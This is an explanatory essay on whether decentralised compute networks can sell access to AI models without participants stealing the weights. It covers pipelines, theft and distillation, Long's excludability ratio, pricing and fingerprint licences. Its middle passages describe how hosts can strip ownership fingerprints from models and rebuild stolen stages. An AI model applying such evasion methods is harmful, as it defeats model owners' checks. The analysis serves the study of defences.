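# Whether decentralised compute networks can sell access to AI models without leaking the weights

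## How a network of strangers' machines runs a model, and what can leak

A decentralised compute network is a pool of computers, owned by many unrelated people and firms, that together do work that would otherwise need a data centre. The owners connect their machines over the internet, usually in return for payment. Since 2022, several of these networks have run large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and a few have trained them. Anyone who has paid to train a model might want to sell access to it this way. But a machine must hold all or part of the model in memory to run it, and the machine's owner can ordinarily read that memory.

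The owner would want the weights, the numbers set during training. A model consists of its weights and an architecture, the fixed recipe of arithmetic that uses them. With both, anyone can run the model. Developers often publish the architecture, which takes little effort to write down, so the weights are the valuable part. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference, and a language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

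The weights of a large model need a lot of memory. BLOOM, an openly released model from 2022, has 176 billion weights and needs more than 350 GB of memory on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* that it would fill 44 RTX 3070 gaming cards. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory needed, to about 1 GB per billion weights. At that rate, the 2.4-trillion-weight model now available for download from Alibaba's Qwen family would need about 2,400 GB. Training needs even more memory than running a model, and adjusting all of BLOOM's weights with a standard method takes almost 3 TB.

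A big model can run on one small graphics card that loads the weights from ordinary memory a few layers at a time. But the whole model must then pass through the card for every token, which takes at least 5.5 seconds for BLOOM. That is too slow for a chatbot, though someone who had stolen the weights might accept the delay.

### Whole copies and stages

A network can share the work in two basic ways. Under data parallelism, every node (one machine in the network) holds the entire model. To answer requests, each node handles different ones and doesn't need to communicate with the others. To train the model, each node processes different data and the nodes regularly average their results. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes this as the simplest approach to distributed training. A popular variant, DiLoCo, lets nodes work alone for up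 to 500 steps between averagings, which suits slow home connections. However, each node in DiLoCo still holds a replica of the model, as Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* explains. Without further protection, data parallelism therefore gives every participant the weights from the start.

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one below. Pipeline parallelism divides the stack into stages, which are blocks of consecutive layers, and each node holds one stage. A node passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the node with the next stage. Tensor parallelism instead splits each layer across several chips, but all the chips must then exchange results after every layer, so engineers mostly keep it inside one server. Pipeline nodes only have to communicate with their neighbours, which is feasible over an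 internet connection.

Borzunov and colleagues tested a four-stage pipeline on a small version of BLOOM, with 7.1 billion weights in 30 layers. The stages had 8, 7, 8 and 7 layers and ran on one graphics card each. Their four cards sat in a single machine; suppose instead that four strangers own them. A request would go like this:

1. The user's own software, the client, turns the prompt into lists of 4,096 numbers, one list per token, and sends them to the first node.
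2. The first node runs layers 1 to 8 and sends its activations to the second, which runs layers 9 to 15. The third node runs layers 16 to 23 and the fourth runs 24 to 30.
3. The fourth node returns its output to the client, which converts it into a score for every possible next token and picks one.
4. The client sends the new token round the same route, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

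Generating a 200-token answer takes 200 trips through all four machines. Each node caches its earlier work on the conversation, so after the first trip only the newest token's activations have to travel. For a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model of 2020, these take up only 24 KiB per token between stages. As SemiAnalysis' *Pipeline parallelism* explains, a single request occupies only one stage at a time, so the network needs many requests at once to keep all its machines busy.

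No weights move during this process. The owner of the third node sees the activations that enter and leave it, but has only 8 of the 30 layers, which cannot produce an answer on their own.

Home machines drop out, so a network needs replicas, which are copies of the same stage on different nodes. In Petals, built by Borzunov and colleagues, the client keeps the activations it has sent to each stage. If a node vanishes halfway through an answer, the client finds another node with the same layers and sends it the saved activations. *PARALLAX* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a serving system that assembles a new chain for each client from whichever replicas are fastest at that moment. But replicas also make the weights easier to steal. With three replicas of each of four stages, the network has twelve places to fill, and a thief who wants the second stage can get it from any of three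 people.

Who assigns stages to nodes also matters. A Petals server picks its own layers, choosing those with the least capacity behind them. In *Agora* (2026), a paper on training models over the internet, a central server called the Authorizer assigns each new node to a stage that is short of machines. The stated reason is speed, since the weakest stage limits the whole pipeline, but the arrangement also stops a participant from requesting the stages it has not yet seen. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that goes further, assigning nodes to places at random without telling them which stage they have.

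### What the networks serve

Petals is an early example of shared inference, advertised by its makers as a way to run language models at home, "BitTorrent-style". Each volunteer loads a few of a model's layers and joins others who serve the rest. Its project page gives a top speed of 6 tokens a second for Llama 2, Meta's 70-billion-weight model from 2023, and 4 for the larger Falcon, which has 180 billion weights. Those figures are now dated, and Tong and colleagues have measured throughput averaging 1.58 times that of existing decentralised systems, and at most 3.6 times. But Petals showed that shared inference is feasible. In one test, 14 small servers across Europe and North America ran the full BLOOM model at 0.83 tokens a second, more than four times the theoretical limit for a single graphics card loading the weights from ordinary memory.

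Petals did nothing to hide the weights and didn't need to, because its models were open-weight, meaning their developers had published the weights for download. Someone who wanted all of Llama 2 could request it from Meta.

Networks operating in 2026 mostly serve the same kind of model:

- Chutes, which runs on the Bittensor network, describes itself as a decentralised provider for running open-source models. Its menu of 8 November 2026, on Chutes' *Private inference*, had 18 entries, from the DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen, Kimi, Gemma and Hy families. One of them, Qwen3.8-Max, is a doubtful case: Qwen describes it as an official version with extra features, built on the model it offers for download, so the exact weights may not be public.
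- Darkbloom sends requests to idle Apple computers. The price list in Eigen Labs' *Cost-Efficient Private AI Inference on Verified Macs* has two models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, both open-weight.
- Gonka lets the owners of its machines vote on which models to add, according to Gonka's *FAQ*. The models named in Gonka's *Kimi K2.6 Bootstrap* are versions of Qwen, Kimi and GLM, again from developers that publish weights.

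So these services are poor evidence on whether a network can keep weights secret, because they have had little need to. Splitting a model to fit it across several machines is a different engineering problem from splitting it to hide the weights, and some services do not split the model at all. Mesh LLM, open-source software for pooling spare GPUs, runs the full model on any node with enough memory and divides it only when necessary. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their specialist parts ("experts") for each token, it gives every node the shared core of the model plus a selection of experts, and the node runs these as a complete model. This avoids traffic between nodes, but it also puts a working model on each owner's disk.

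### Where the model came from

A network that does need secrecy, because somebody must earn back the cost of training, can be in one of two situations.

In one, the network trained the model itself, in a pipeline, and no participant ever held all of it. Pluralis Research, where Long works, is building networks of this sort. Its first public run, in September 2025, produced a 7.5-billion-weight model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs, according to Pluralis' description of its training software. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists two successors, an 8-billion-weight model in May 2026 and a 13-billion-weight one that September. These models are small by 2026 standards. The September run was a systems test on 62.4 billion tokens of text, compared with 531.8 billion for the May run.

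Pluralis' *Agora* promises that "no one GPU has to hold the full model", but one participant can own many GPUs. During the May run, the public *Agora* dashboard showed Pluralis' own machines supplying 92% of the computing power and outside contributors 8%. With that share, Pluralis very probably had every stage of the model on its own hardware at some point. The claim that nobody ever held a full copy therefore depends on both the pipeline and how widely a network spreads its stages among independent owners.

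In the other situation, an outside owner places a finished model on the network. Chutes, for instance, invites customers to deploy custom models. Because the owner has a complete original, they can scramble the weights before handing them over or keep a few layers on their own machines, and they can take the model elsewhere if they are unhappy with the network. A network that trains its own model has no such owner. It has to protect the weights while they are still changing, and the people who might steal the model are the ones training it.

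### Three ways for a model to get out

The simplest leak is an exact copy of the weights. Under data parallelism, one participant can make it by copying a file. In the four-stage pipeline, it takes four owners who pool their layers, or one person who leaves and rejoins under new names until they have held all four stages. The pieces fit together as long as the weights stay fixed. A thief can also compress the copy to half its size without a loss that customers would notice. When Borzunov and colleagues compared BLOOM at 16 and 8 bits per weight on three standard tests, the average scores were 70.1% and 70.3%, respectively.

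A thief may instead end up with pieces that do not fit together, and rebuild a working equivalent from them. The pieces do not fit if the weights change between one theft and the next, either because training is still going on or because the network alters them on purpose, as Long and colleagues propose. A first stage copied on Monday then produces activations that a second stage copied on Friday cannot use. But each piece still contains much of what the model learned in training, and the thief can train the mismatched stages further until they work together. Long and colleagues therefore count a theft as successful if the rebuilt model performs as well as the original, whatever its weights look like, and takes much less computing to produce. The important measure is how much computing the thief saves.

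The last kind of leak is distillation, in which a customer sends the model many questions and trains another model to imitate its answers. The customer doesn't need to own a node or see any of the weights, and the new model can have a different architecture. Hiding the weights doesn't prevent this, because distillation uses only the answers, which the network sells.

### Secret weights and private prompts

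Many products on these networks are labelled "private inference", which usually refers to the privacy of the customer's text rather than the model. Ritual's *Privacy Challenges in the Age of Open Weights Large Language Models* defines the goal as running a user's prompt through a model while keeping the prompt hidden from whoever runs the model. Borzunov and colleagues warn that the servers with a model's first layers may be able to recover what the user typed, and they advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust.

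Darkbloom encrypts prompts so that the owner of the Mac running the model cannot read them, but the models on its price list are free to download. Phala's *Kimi K3* (2026) offers a 2.8-trillion-weight model, which it describes as open-weight, inside secure hardware. This is a protected area of the chip that the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Ten of the 18 entries on the Chutes menu have "TEE", the abbreviation for such hardware, in their names. The same hardware could in principle hide weights as well as prompts, but a service that has only run public models has not shown that it can, because nobody has had a reason to break in to steal the weights.

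Keeping the weights secret does not protect the user's privacy. In the pipeline that Long and colleagues describe, no participant can assemble the model, but the first stage still receives the user's input.

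## Why a network that must repay training costs needs exclusive weights

Most of the cost of a model comes before the first customer arrives. To recover it, the owner has to charge more for each answer than the answer costs to produce, and customers will pay that price only if they cannot get the same answers for less elsewhere. Economists studied this problem for inventions in general in the 1960s.

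Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated an invention as information, which is expensive to discover but cheap to pass on. An inventor who sells it therefore creates a competitor, because "any one purchaser can destroy the monopoly" by reproducing the information at almost no cost. Arrow thought patents only partly prevent this, since using information tends to reveal it and employees carry it from firm to firm.

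Appropriability is how much of a thing's value its maker can capture. Teece writes in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, that it depends mainly on the nature of the technology and how well the law protects it. The formula for Coca-Cola syrup is tightly protected, while protection is loose for the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for planning problems that anyone can use after reading about it. Teece considered tight protection the exception.

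Excludability is how well a seller can keep people who don't pay from using a product. Long and colleagues point out that in a network that sells access to a model, the product is the ability to query the model, and excludability disappears once a participant can query a copy elsewhere. Excludability usually helps a seller capture value but doesn't guarantee it. A company can earn nothing from an exclusive model that nobody wants, or give away a good model and make money from a complementary product or service.

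An AI company that runs its model in its own data centre can protect the weights fairly well. Teece observed that a trade secret works only if a firm can offer its product to the public while keeping the underlying technology hidden. A chatbot meets this condition because customers receive text while the weights stay on the company's servers, but a decentralised network holds the weights in the memory of strangers' machines.

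### Long's argument for Protocol Models

Alexander Long has argued in several papers and essays that a network must keep its weights exclusive to pay its trainers. As the founder and head of Pluralis, he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI* (Weiss, 2025, Fortune) reports that the investors received shares and a warrant for a cryptocurrency if Pluralis launches one. Everyone who wrote *Unextractable Protocol Models* works there too. These ties are a good reason to check each step of the argument, though they don't make it wrong.

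Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Training a large model costs so much that the people who pay for it need to recoup their money. Volunteers and donors cannot cover it at the largest scale.
2. In the long run, the money has to come from the people who use the model.
3. Anyone with a copy of the weights can serve the model from a data centre at a lower cost than the network can.
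4. Customers would go to the copier, the trainers would earn nothing, and people who foresaw this would not join the training. The weights must therefore be unextractable: no participant or group can obtain a usable copy for less computing than it takes to train the model from scratch.

Long calls a model with this property a Protocol Model. *A Third Path* (Long, 2025) adds that a company could copy the weights, compress them and use them privately. The network would then lose a customer even if nobody sold access to the copy.

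A comparison of scale suggests that volunteers could not supply enough computing power for training. Long notes that Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 1.2 billion billion calculations per second in March 2020, when people donated computer time to study the coronavirus. The 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 could do about 300 times as much. Payment does attract hardware. Bitcoin miners drew about 17 gigawatts in 2022, some 70 times what those chips would need. However, Bitcoin's specialised chips cannot train a model, and miners don't have to exchange activations over a home connection. The comparison is therefore good evidence against relying on volunteers, but weaker evidence that a paid network would outgrow the big companies.

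### Credentials

A company that owns a model can bill its customers. For a network without such an owner, Long proposes credentials, which are digital tickets that the network requires for every request. People earn these tickets during training in proportion to the computing they contribute, so someone who supplied 1% of it would get 1% of the tickets and could use or sell them. Each ticket works once. The network then absorbs it and issues a new one to the trainers, who can sell that too. A stake in the model therefore keeps earning money as long as people use it.

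Long would also reward people for joining early, before anyone knows whether the model will be good. One suggestion is to make the reward proportional to the model's loss, a measure of its errors that falls steeply at the start of training. An hour of work at a loss of 8 would then earn four times as much as an hour at a loss of 2. The model's designers could be the only participants early on, which would give them a large stake for relatively little work.

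Long leaves the technical details of this scheme to later work, including how tickets circulate, which greatly affects the economics. He expects customers to pay "a rate decided by a competitive market". But if hundreds of trainers hold tickets to the same model and get used tickets straight back, they can undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving. Keeping outsiders away from the weights doesn't prevent this. The network would also have to limit the number of tickets in circulation or set a minimum price.

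Credentials can't restrict access to a model that people can copy. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), a paper on charging for models that people run on their own machines, describes the obvious way to enforce a credential, which is to have a program check for a valid signature before it runs the model. Someone who holds both the program and the weights can find and delete the check and keep the model. Credentials work in a pipeline because no participant can run the model alone.

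### The price a copier can beat

Suppose a network spends $100 million on training and expects to sell 50 trillion tokens before customers move on to something better. To recover the training cost, it needs $2 per million tokens. If serving a million tokens costs another $2, the network must charge $4 per million to break even.

A copier with a data centre can serve the same model for $1 per million tokens and has no training costs to recover, so it profits at any price above $1. The network cannot compete on price, because it would lose money below $2 even if it gave up on recovering its training costs.

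The result hardly depends on the copier having cheaper machines. Here are some variations, with all prices per million tokens:

| Situation | The network must charge | The rival must charge |
|---|---|---|
| The network serves at $2 and a copier at $1 | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| Both serve at $1 | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| The network uses idle machines and serves at $0.50 | $2.50 | $1.00 |
| The network serves at $2 but sells only 25 trillion tokens | $6.00 | $1.00 |
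| The rival copies nothing, trains an equal model for $100 million, sells as many tokens and serves at $1 | $4.00 | $3.00 |

The argument therefore doesn't depend on Long's claim that central serving is cheaper. A copier with no training costs to repay can undercut a network whose machines are as good as the copier's, or even somewhat better.

The last row is awkward for Long because a company that trains its own model at full cost, without copying, can still undercut the network by a dollar, however well the weights are protected. A network in this position therefore needs exclusive weights, but it also needs a better model, cheaper training or customers who value something else about it. Long's answer is that pooled hardware could eventually train models larger than any company can, which is a much more ambitious claim than the one about copying. The models that Pluralis has trained so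 far are far from that size.

The network can tolerate the possibility of copying if theft costs nearly as much as training, because there is then little reason to steal. But if a thief spends $20 million to obtain a working copy and then sells 50 trillion tokens, the theft adds only 40 cents per million tokens, and the thief can still charge far less than $4. This is why Long and colleagues measure protection by comparing the cost of the best attack with the cost of training.

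### Paying contributors a fixed rate

A network could instead pay its contributors a set fee for each unit of computing, whether or not the weights leaked. Long has four objections to this, and they differ a lot in quality.

The best argument against paying contributors fees is that somebody must raise the money in advance, which returns control of the project to whoever has $100 million. Paying contributors in shares of the model spares its designers from raising that sum, but the contributors then cover the cost up front, in hardware and electricity, and get nothing back if the model fails.

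Many hardware contributors may not want that risk. Someone with one graphics card and a monthly electricity bill might well prefer the wage. Arrow described how the American military paid suppliers their costs plus a fee when a project was too uncertain for firms to take on at a fixed price. This let the government choose suppliers for their efficiency rather than their ability to bear risk.

Long also objects that payments across borders are slow, that fees would use up small earnings, and that relying on banks would exclude some people. These objections apply to bank payments, and a network could instead pay a fixed rate in cryptocurrency. Several networks already pay the owners of their machines.

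His remaining objection is that people on a fixed rate have no reason to care how the model turns out, so they may send in junk that passes the network's checks and collect the fee. Arrow made the same point about insurance and cost-plus contracts, which weaken the incentive to do well. But giving contributors a small share of the model does little to solve this. If a contributor who owns 0.1% of the model saves $1,000 by sending junk that lowers its value by $10,000, the contributor's share of that loss is only $10.

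The network therefore has to check the work in either case. Long himself suggests that contributors put down a deposit, which the network destroys if a spot check finds bad work. A deposit would work just as well for contributors on a fixed rate, though it would tie up their capital too.

Paying contributors a fixed rate only changes who needs the money back. An investor who has paid $100 million in fees and hopes to recover it by selling access needs exclusive weights as much as the contributors would have. The exception is a payer who doesn't need to earn the money back from access.

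### Sponsors and open-weight models

Such payers exist. A group of 1,000 researchers built BLOOM with a grant of computing time, and its final training run took 117 days and cost about €3 million. Long accepts that this worked but doubts that it can continue, because grant committees decide which projects go ahead, each grant pays for one model rather than a series, and the committees may not have enough computing power to give as models grow.

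Companies are a more important source of free models. Long predicted in 2024 that releasing the product of such expensive training for nothing "is unsustainable and will not continue". He thinks companies release free weights to attract developers early on and will eventually want a return. Releasing weights trained on private data also carries legal risk, which would give companies another reason to stop. Two years after his prediction, companies are still releasing models as large as Kimi K3. Long may still be right, but a network that had planned around his forecast would have missed two years of free models.

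Teece's work suggests why a company might keep giving models away. To make money from an invention, a firm usually also needs what Teece calls complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and customer support. When an invention is easy to imitate, the profits tend to go to whoever owns these assets. The British company EMI developed the CAT scanner and began selling it in the United States in 1973. It lost the lead within six years and left the business two years after that, while later entrants did well. A cloud company with a free model is in a stronger position than EMI was, because it can rent out the machines that run the model.

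Decentralised networks such as Chutes, Darkbloom and Gonka already do the same, so they can do business without exclusive weights. But they can hope to earn only a serving margin, the difference between the price and the cost of running the model. Competition keeps this margin thin because anyone can download the same weights. If the cheapest host can serve a model at $1 per million tokens and the next cheapest at $1.20, the cheapest cannot charge much more than $1.20. A margin of 20 cents per million tokens comes to $10 million on 50 trillion tokens, a tenth of the training bill in the example.

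These networks also own little that their rivals lack. Teece distinguishes specialised assets from generic ones, which have many uses and are easy for competitors to obtain. Graphics cards are generic. A network may have an advantage if its machines would otherwise sit idle, or if customers will pay extra to keep their prompts private. Either advantage could sustain a business that serves models, but it would have to be large to pay for training as well.

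Sponsors of free open-weight models limit what a network can earn from exclusive weights, even if those weights never leak. If a host sells a good open-weight model for $1.20, customers will pay $4 for the network's model only if it is clearly better.

There is also a case for preferring sponsors where they can be found. Arrow argued that information, once it exists, does the most good when people pay only the cost of passing it on, and that charging more always means too few people use it. At $4 per million tokens, the network loses customers who would have paid $3 for tokens that cost $2 to serve. Sponsorship avoids this waste. But a sponsor chooses what to train and whether to release it, so a community that wants a model no sponsor will fund must still raise $100 million from people who will want it repaid.

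### A head start instead of permanent secrecy

The weights only need to stay exclusive until the network has earned back the cost of training the model. If customers abandon models quickly, a thief who needs several months to assemble a copy may finish too late to do much harm.

The value of a head start depends on when the sales come. Suppose the network sells its 50 trillion tokens evenly over a year and a copier appears after six months. The network must then recover the whole training cost from the first 25 trillion tokens, so the training charge rises from $2 to $4 per million and the price rises to $6. If 40 trillion of the tokens sell in the first six months, because customers rush to a new model and then leave for a newer one, the training charge is $2.50 and the price is $4.50, not much more than the $4 price if the weights stayed secret permanently.

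However, rapid ageing helps the network only if the same sales come sooner. If the model becomes obsolete before it has sold 50 trillion tokens, the training charge goes up whether or not anyone steals the weights.

The network also needs a way to get the head start. Data parallelism doesn't provide one, because every participant has the finished weights on the day training ends. A pipeline whose weights take six months to extract would provide a head start. This is the most useful qualification to Long's conclusion, since the weights would only have to be hard to extract for perhaps a year, rather than impossible to extract.

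### Licences and fingerprints

Another approach is to give people the weights under a licence that forbids unpaid use. Software companies have long relied on licences, but a licence is only useful if the owner can find out who has broken it and take action against them. Both are difficult in a network of anonymous participants in many countries.

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) cites two cases from 2024 as motivation. In the first, a student project at Stanford released a model called Llama3-V, and outsiders showed from its answers that it derived from a Chinese model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which the team had not credited. The team withdrew it. In the second, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b online, which was a proprietary model that its developer had shared privately with early users. The Stanford team was open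 to public embarrassment, but the person who posted miqu-1-70b could not be identified by name, and the weights were already public.

Researchers at several universities and the Sentient Foundation developed OML (Open-access, Monetizable and Loyal) as an attempt to make licences enforceable without courts. In the version that Cheng and colleagues consider ready to use, the owner first trains the model to give particular answers to a set of secret questions. These question-and-answer pairs are the model's fingerprints. A company that wants to host the model signs a licence, puts down a deposit and agrees to obtain a permission for every request. Inspectors posing as customers then send the secret questions to public AI services. According to *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025), an answer that matches the fingerprinted model's confirms a violation if the host had no permission for that request.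 The host can then lose its deposit. The Sentient Foundation's own platform would issue the permissions and hold the deposits, so the researchers have a stake in their conclusion, as Long has in his.

If a host fails to report a share α of its requests, and the inspectors ask n secret questions, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. With 100 questions, that chance is 99.4% for a host that hides 5% of its traffic and 63% for one that hides 1%. The deposit must be large enough that a host would lose money on average by cheating. In the pricing example, a host that avoids the $2 training charge on a trillion tokens saves $2 million. At a 63% chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed about $3.2 million, which few owners of home computers could afford. Deposits also don't deter thieves who never signed the licence, because they haven't paid one.

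Cheng and colleagues describe the protection as "next-day security" because it catches misuse only after it happens, and they rate it as partly resistant to someone who holds the weights. In their tests, a model of about 7 billion weights could hold around 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of ability. When they trained the model further on ordinary data, as a host might do for its own customers, at least half of the fingerprints typically survived.

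Fingerprints face a harder test when the host is trying to remove them. Nasery and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the OML paper, attacked ten fingerprinting methods, assuming that the host had the weights and knew the method but not the secret questions. For nine of the ten methods, the attacks stopped between 94% and 100% of the fingerprints from showing up. The models generally kept at least 90% of their performance on ordinary tasks, and often more than 95%.

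The attacks exploit how most fingerprints work. A model that has memorised a secret answer gives it unusually high probability, so the host can look for words with such high probabilities and make the model output others. Training the fingerprint less firmly doesn't help, because ordinary further training then erases it. Other methods use gibberish questions, which the host can detect and block with a small language model.

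The tenth method resisted the attack better. It gives the model a slight statistical preference for certain words when it answers questions on one subject, such as health. The attack hid this preference in 65% of answers and reduced the model's performance by 8%. An inspector can ask more than once, and if the answers were independent, the host would have a 1.3% chance of escaping detection after ten questions. However, the host might work out which subject to avoid.

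Newer methods have improved on this. *iSeal* (2025) presents an encrypted fingerprint and reports that it still works when the secret questions leak or the host tampers with the answers. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), an attacker who had obtained half of the fingerprints could completely erase that half with a little extra training, but fingerprints spread over many prompts survived better.

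Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, ask a suspect model ordinary questions instead of secret ones. They then calculate how probable each word of its answers would be under the owner's model and under several unrelated models. A copy should resemble the owner's model most. They tested this on copies altered by, for example, further training, merging with another model or compression. At a threshold that flags 3% of innocent models, the method caught between 87% and 100% of the copies for five of the six original models, but only 54% for Llama 3.1 8B. A 3% error rate is acceptable for deciding whom to investigate, but if the network confiscated deposits on this evidence alone, it would punish about 30 of every 1,000 honest hosts.

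Fingerprints are more practical for an owner who brings a finished model than for a network that trains its own, because the owner can add them in private. A network would have to pass the secret questions through its pipeline during training, and whoever runs a first-stage node could read them.

On current evidence, a licence with fingerprints and a deposit could work among established hosting companies, which have money and a reputation to lose. It is a poor substitute for exclusive weights in an open network, where a thief can leave under one name and return under another. It also does nothing about the private use that worries Long. Inspectors can only query a service they can reach, and a company that runs a stolen copy for its own staff has no reason to give them access.

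## How replication cost sets the standard of protection

Protection of the weights doesn't have to be absolute, because a thief gains nothing by paying more to steal them than it would cost to train an equivalent model from scratch at the time. Protection therefore never needs to raise the cost of theft above that amount, called the replication cost.

Long built his 2024 standard on this reasoning, but the standard is pass or fail. A network would fail it even if stealing the model cost 99% as much as training it, although a thief who saves 1% is hardly a threat. The later paper on Unextractable Protocol Models adds a way to measure degrees of protection.

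### The excludability ratio

Long and colleagues write M for the model that the network trained, M′ for the model that an attacker ends up with, and C for the compute needed to obtain a model. The excludability ratio is then

E = C(M′) / C(M)

The numerator counts all the compute the attacker uses, including what they contribute while taking part in the network and any training they do afterwards. Long and colleagues allow compute to be measured in arithmetic operations, GPU-hours or money, but the choice can change the ratio. If the attacker's data centre does arithmetic at half the cost of the network's scattered machines, a ratio of 0.6 in operations is 0.3 in money.

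The two models must also perform about equally well. Long and colleagues choose a performance measure P and a tolerance ε, and count M′ as equivalent to M if P(M) and P(M′) differ by no more than ε. Their example is perplexity with a tolerance of 0.5. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. If the network's model scores 20, a copy counts as equivalent if it scores from 19.5 to 20.5.

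A thief may not care about this line. Training improves a model quickly at first and then more slowly, so a thief who accepts a slightly worse model could stop training much sooner and sell it at a discount.

Perplexity also misses much of what customers pay for. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, explains that perplexity describes the raw model and doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss (the quantity behind perplexity) but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. A copy could match a model's perplexity and still be a clearly worse product, so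 a network would do better to measure performance on the work its customers want done.

### From a full leak to a full retraining

An attacker who has only the published code and data must pay for the whole training run, so the ratio is 1. Long and colleagues are willing to publish both because they rely only on keeping the weights secret.

If the attacker instead breaks the network's security and takes all the weights at once, the ratio is 0. Long and colleagues call this extremely unlikely, but only because they assume standard security measures are in place. During Pluralis' May run, the company's own machines supplied 92% of the computing power, so a break-in at Pluralis alone might have been enough.

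An attacker can also collect the stages one after another from a network that does nothing to stop it. The cost is that of keeping machines in the network long enough to collect them all. If this cost $20,000 for a $100 million model, the ratio would be 0.0002. Because the network pays its contributors, the attacker might even recover the $20,000.

An attacker who has most of the weights can keep those fixed and train the rest. Long and colleagues call the resulting cost ratio α and leave its value open. Frozen stages still add to the cost, so holding three of four equal stages does not by itself bring α down to a quarter. Training a layer involves three steps that take roughly equal amounts of arithmetic: running the text forward, passing the error back, and working out how to change the weights. A frozen stage skips the third step but still needs the first. If the missing stage is the first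 one, the error also has to pass back through the other three, and each token takes about 75% of the arithmetic of ordinary training. If the missing stage is the last one, each token takes about 50%. Any further saving has to come from training on fewer tokens, and only an experiment can show how many are needed.

The same symbol also applies to an attacker who has every stage, but in incompatible versions, and trains them until they work together. For this case, Long and colleagues measured a value of about 0.6 in a model with a billion weights.

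That number is an upper limit. The ratio is defined for the best possible attack, and testing a few attacks can't show that any of them is the best. A better attack would lower the ratio, and Long and colleagues describe one. If an attacker could get the network to process the same input at two different times, they could calculate how the pieces fit together, and the ratio would drop close to zero. Long and colleagues argue that this attack is impractical and easy to prevent, but their statement that the ratio "does not fall below 0.6" is true only of the attacks they tested.

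Attacks that usually fail still matter if they are cheap to repeat. An attempt that costs $50,000 and works one time in a hundred costs $5 million per success on average, which is 5% of the cost of a $100 million model.

### Whether a ratio of 0.1 is enough

Long and colleagues write that a ratio above 0.1 is very likely out of reach for individual attackers and coalitions, since a tenth of the training compute is still enormous. They offer no calculation for this.

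The claim is reasonable for people who have only the machines they bring to the network. Suppose training takes 100 days and a coalition's machines make up 1% of the network. At a ratio of 0.1, the coalition would need 1,000 days to finish its copy. But once it has the pieces, it can do the remaining work anywhere, including in a rented data centre, so its budget matters more than its share of the network.

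A tenth of the training cost varies widely between models. Long put the cost of training the largest models at "hundreds of millions to billions of dollars", and a tenth of that would stop any hobbyist, though not a large company. BLOOM's final training run cost about €3 million, so at a ratio of 0.1 a copy would cost €300,000, which a start-up could afford. A thief would pay $100,000 to copy a $1 million model.

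The models that decentralised networks have trained so far are cheaper still. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so Pluralis' run in May, with 8 billion weights and 531.8 billion tokens, needed about 2.6 × 10²² operations. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, repeating the run in a data centre would cost about $53,000. A thief would pay $32,000 at a ratio of 0.6 and about $5,000 at 0.1. Training such a model costs too little for any ratio to deter copying.

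### What frontier training costs

Developers rarely publish the cost of training their best models. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic has confirmed that this count includes reinforcement learning. On the same assumptions about chips and rent, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $210 million. Many of the models took considerably fewer, so $100 million is a realistic training cost for a very good model in 2026, though the largest ones may well cost more.

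A rival could not necessarily do it for that price. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure. The final training run is also a small part of what such a company spends. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A single $210 million run would be about 2% of that quarter's company-wide total.

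A rival who wants to match a closed model has to repeat some of the research that led to it. A network that published its code and data would spare its rivals that work. Publishing may attract contributors, but it also lowers the replication cost to little more than the price of the final training run.

### Replication gets cheaper every month

The excludability ratio compares the cost of an attack with what the network originally paid to train the model. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, so the original cost soon becomes a poor guide to what a rival would have to pay.

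The computation needed to match an existing model has been falling for a long time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the number of operations needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. Hardware also improved, by a factor of about 11 over seven years at the original rate of Moore's law, and the two gains multiply.

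Language models have improved faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the training methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained in several sizes with the same methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) a year, or about 6.

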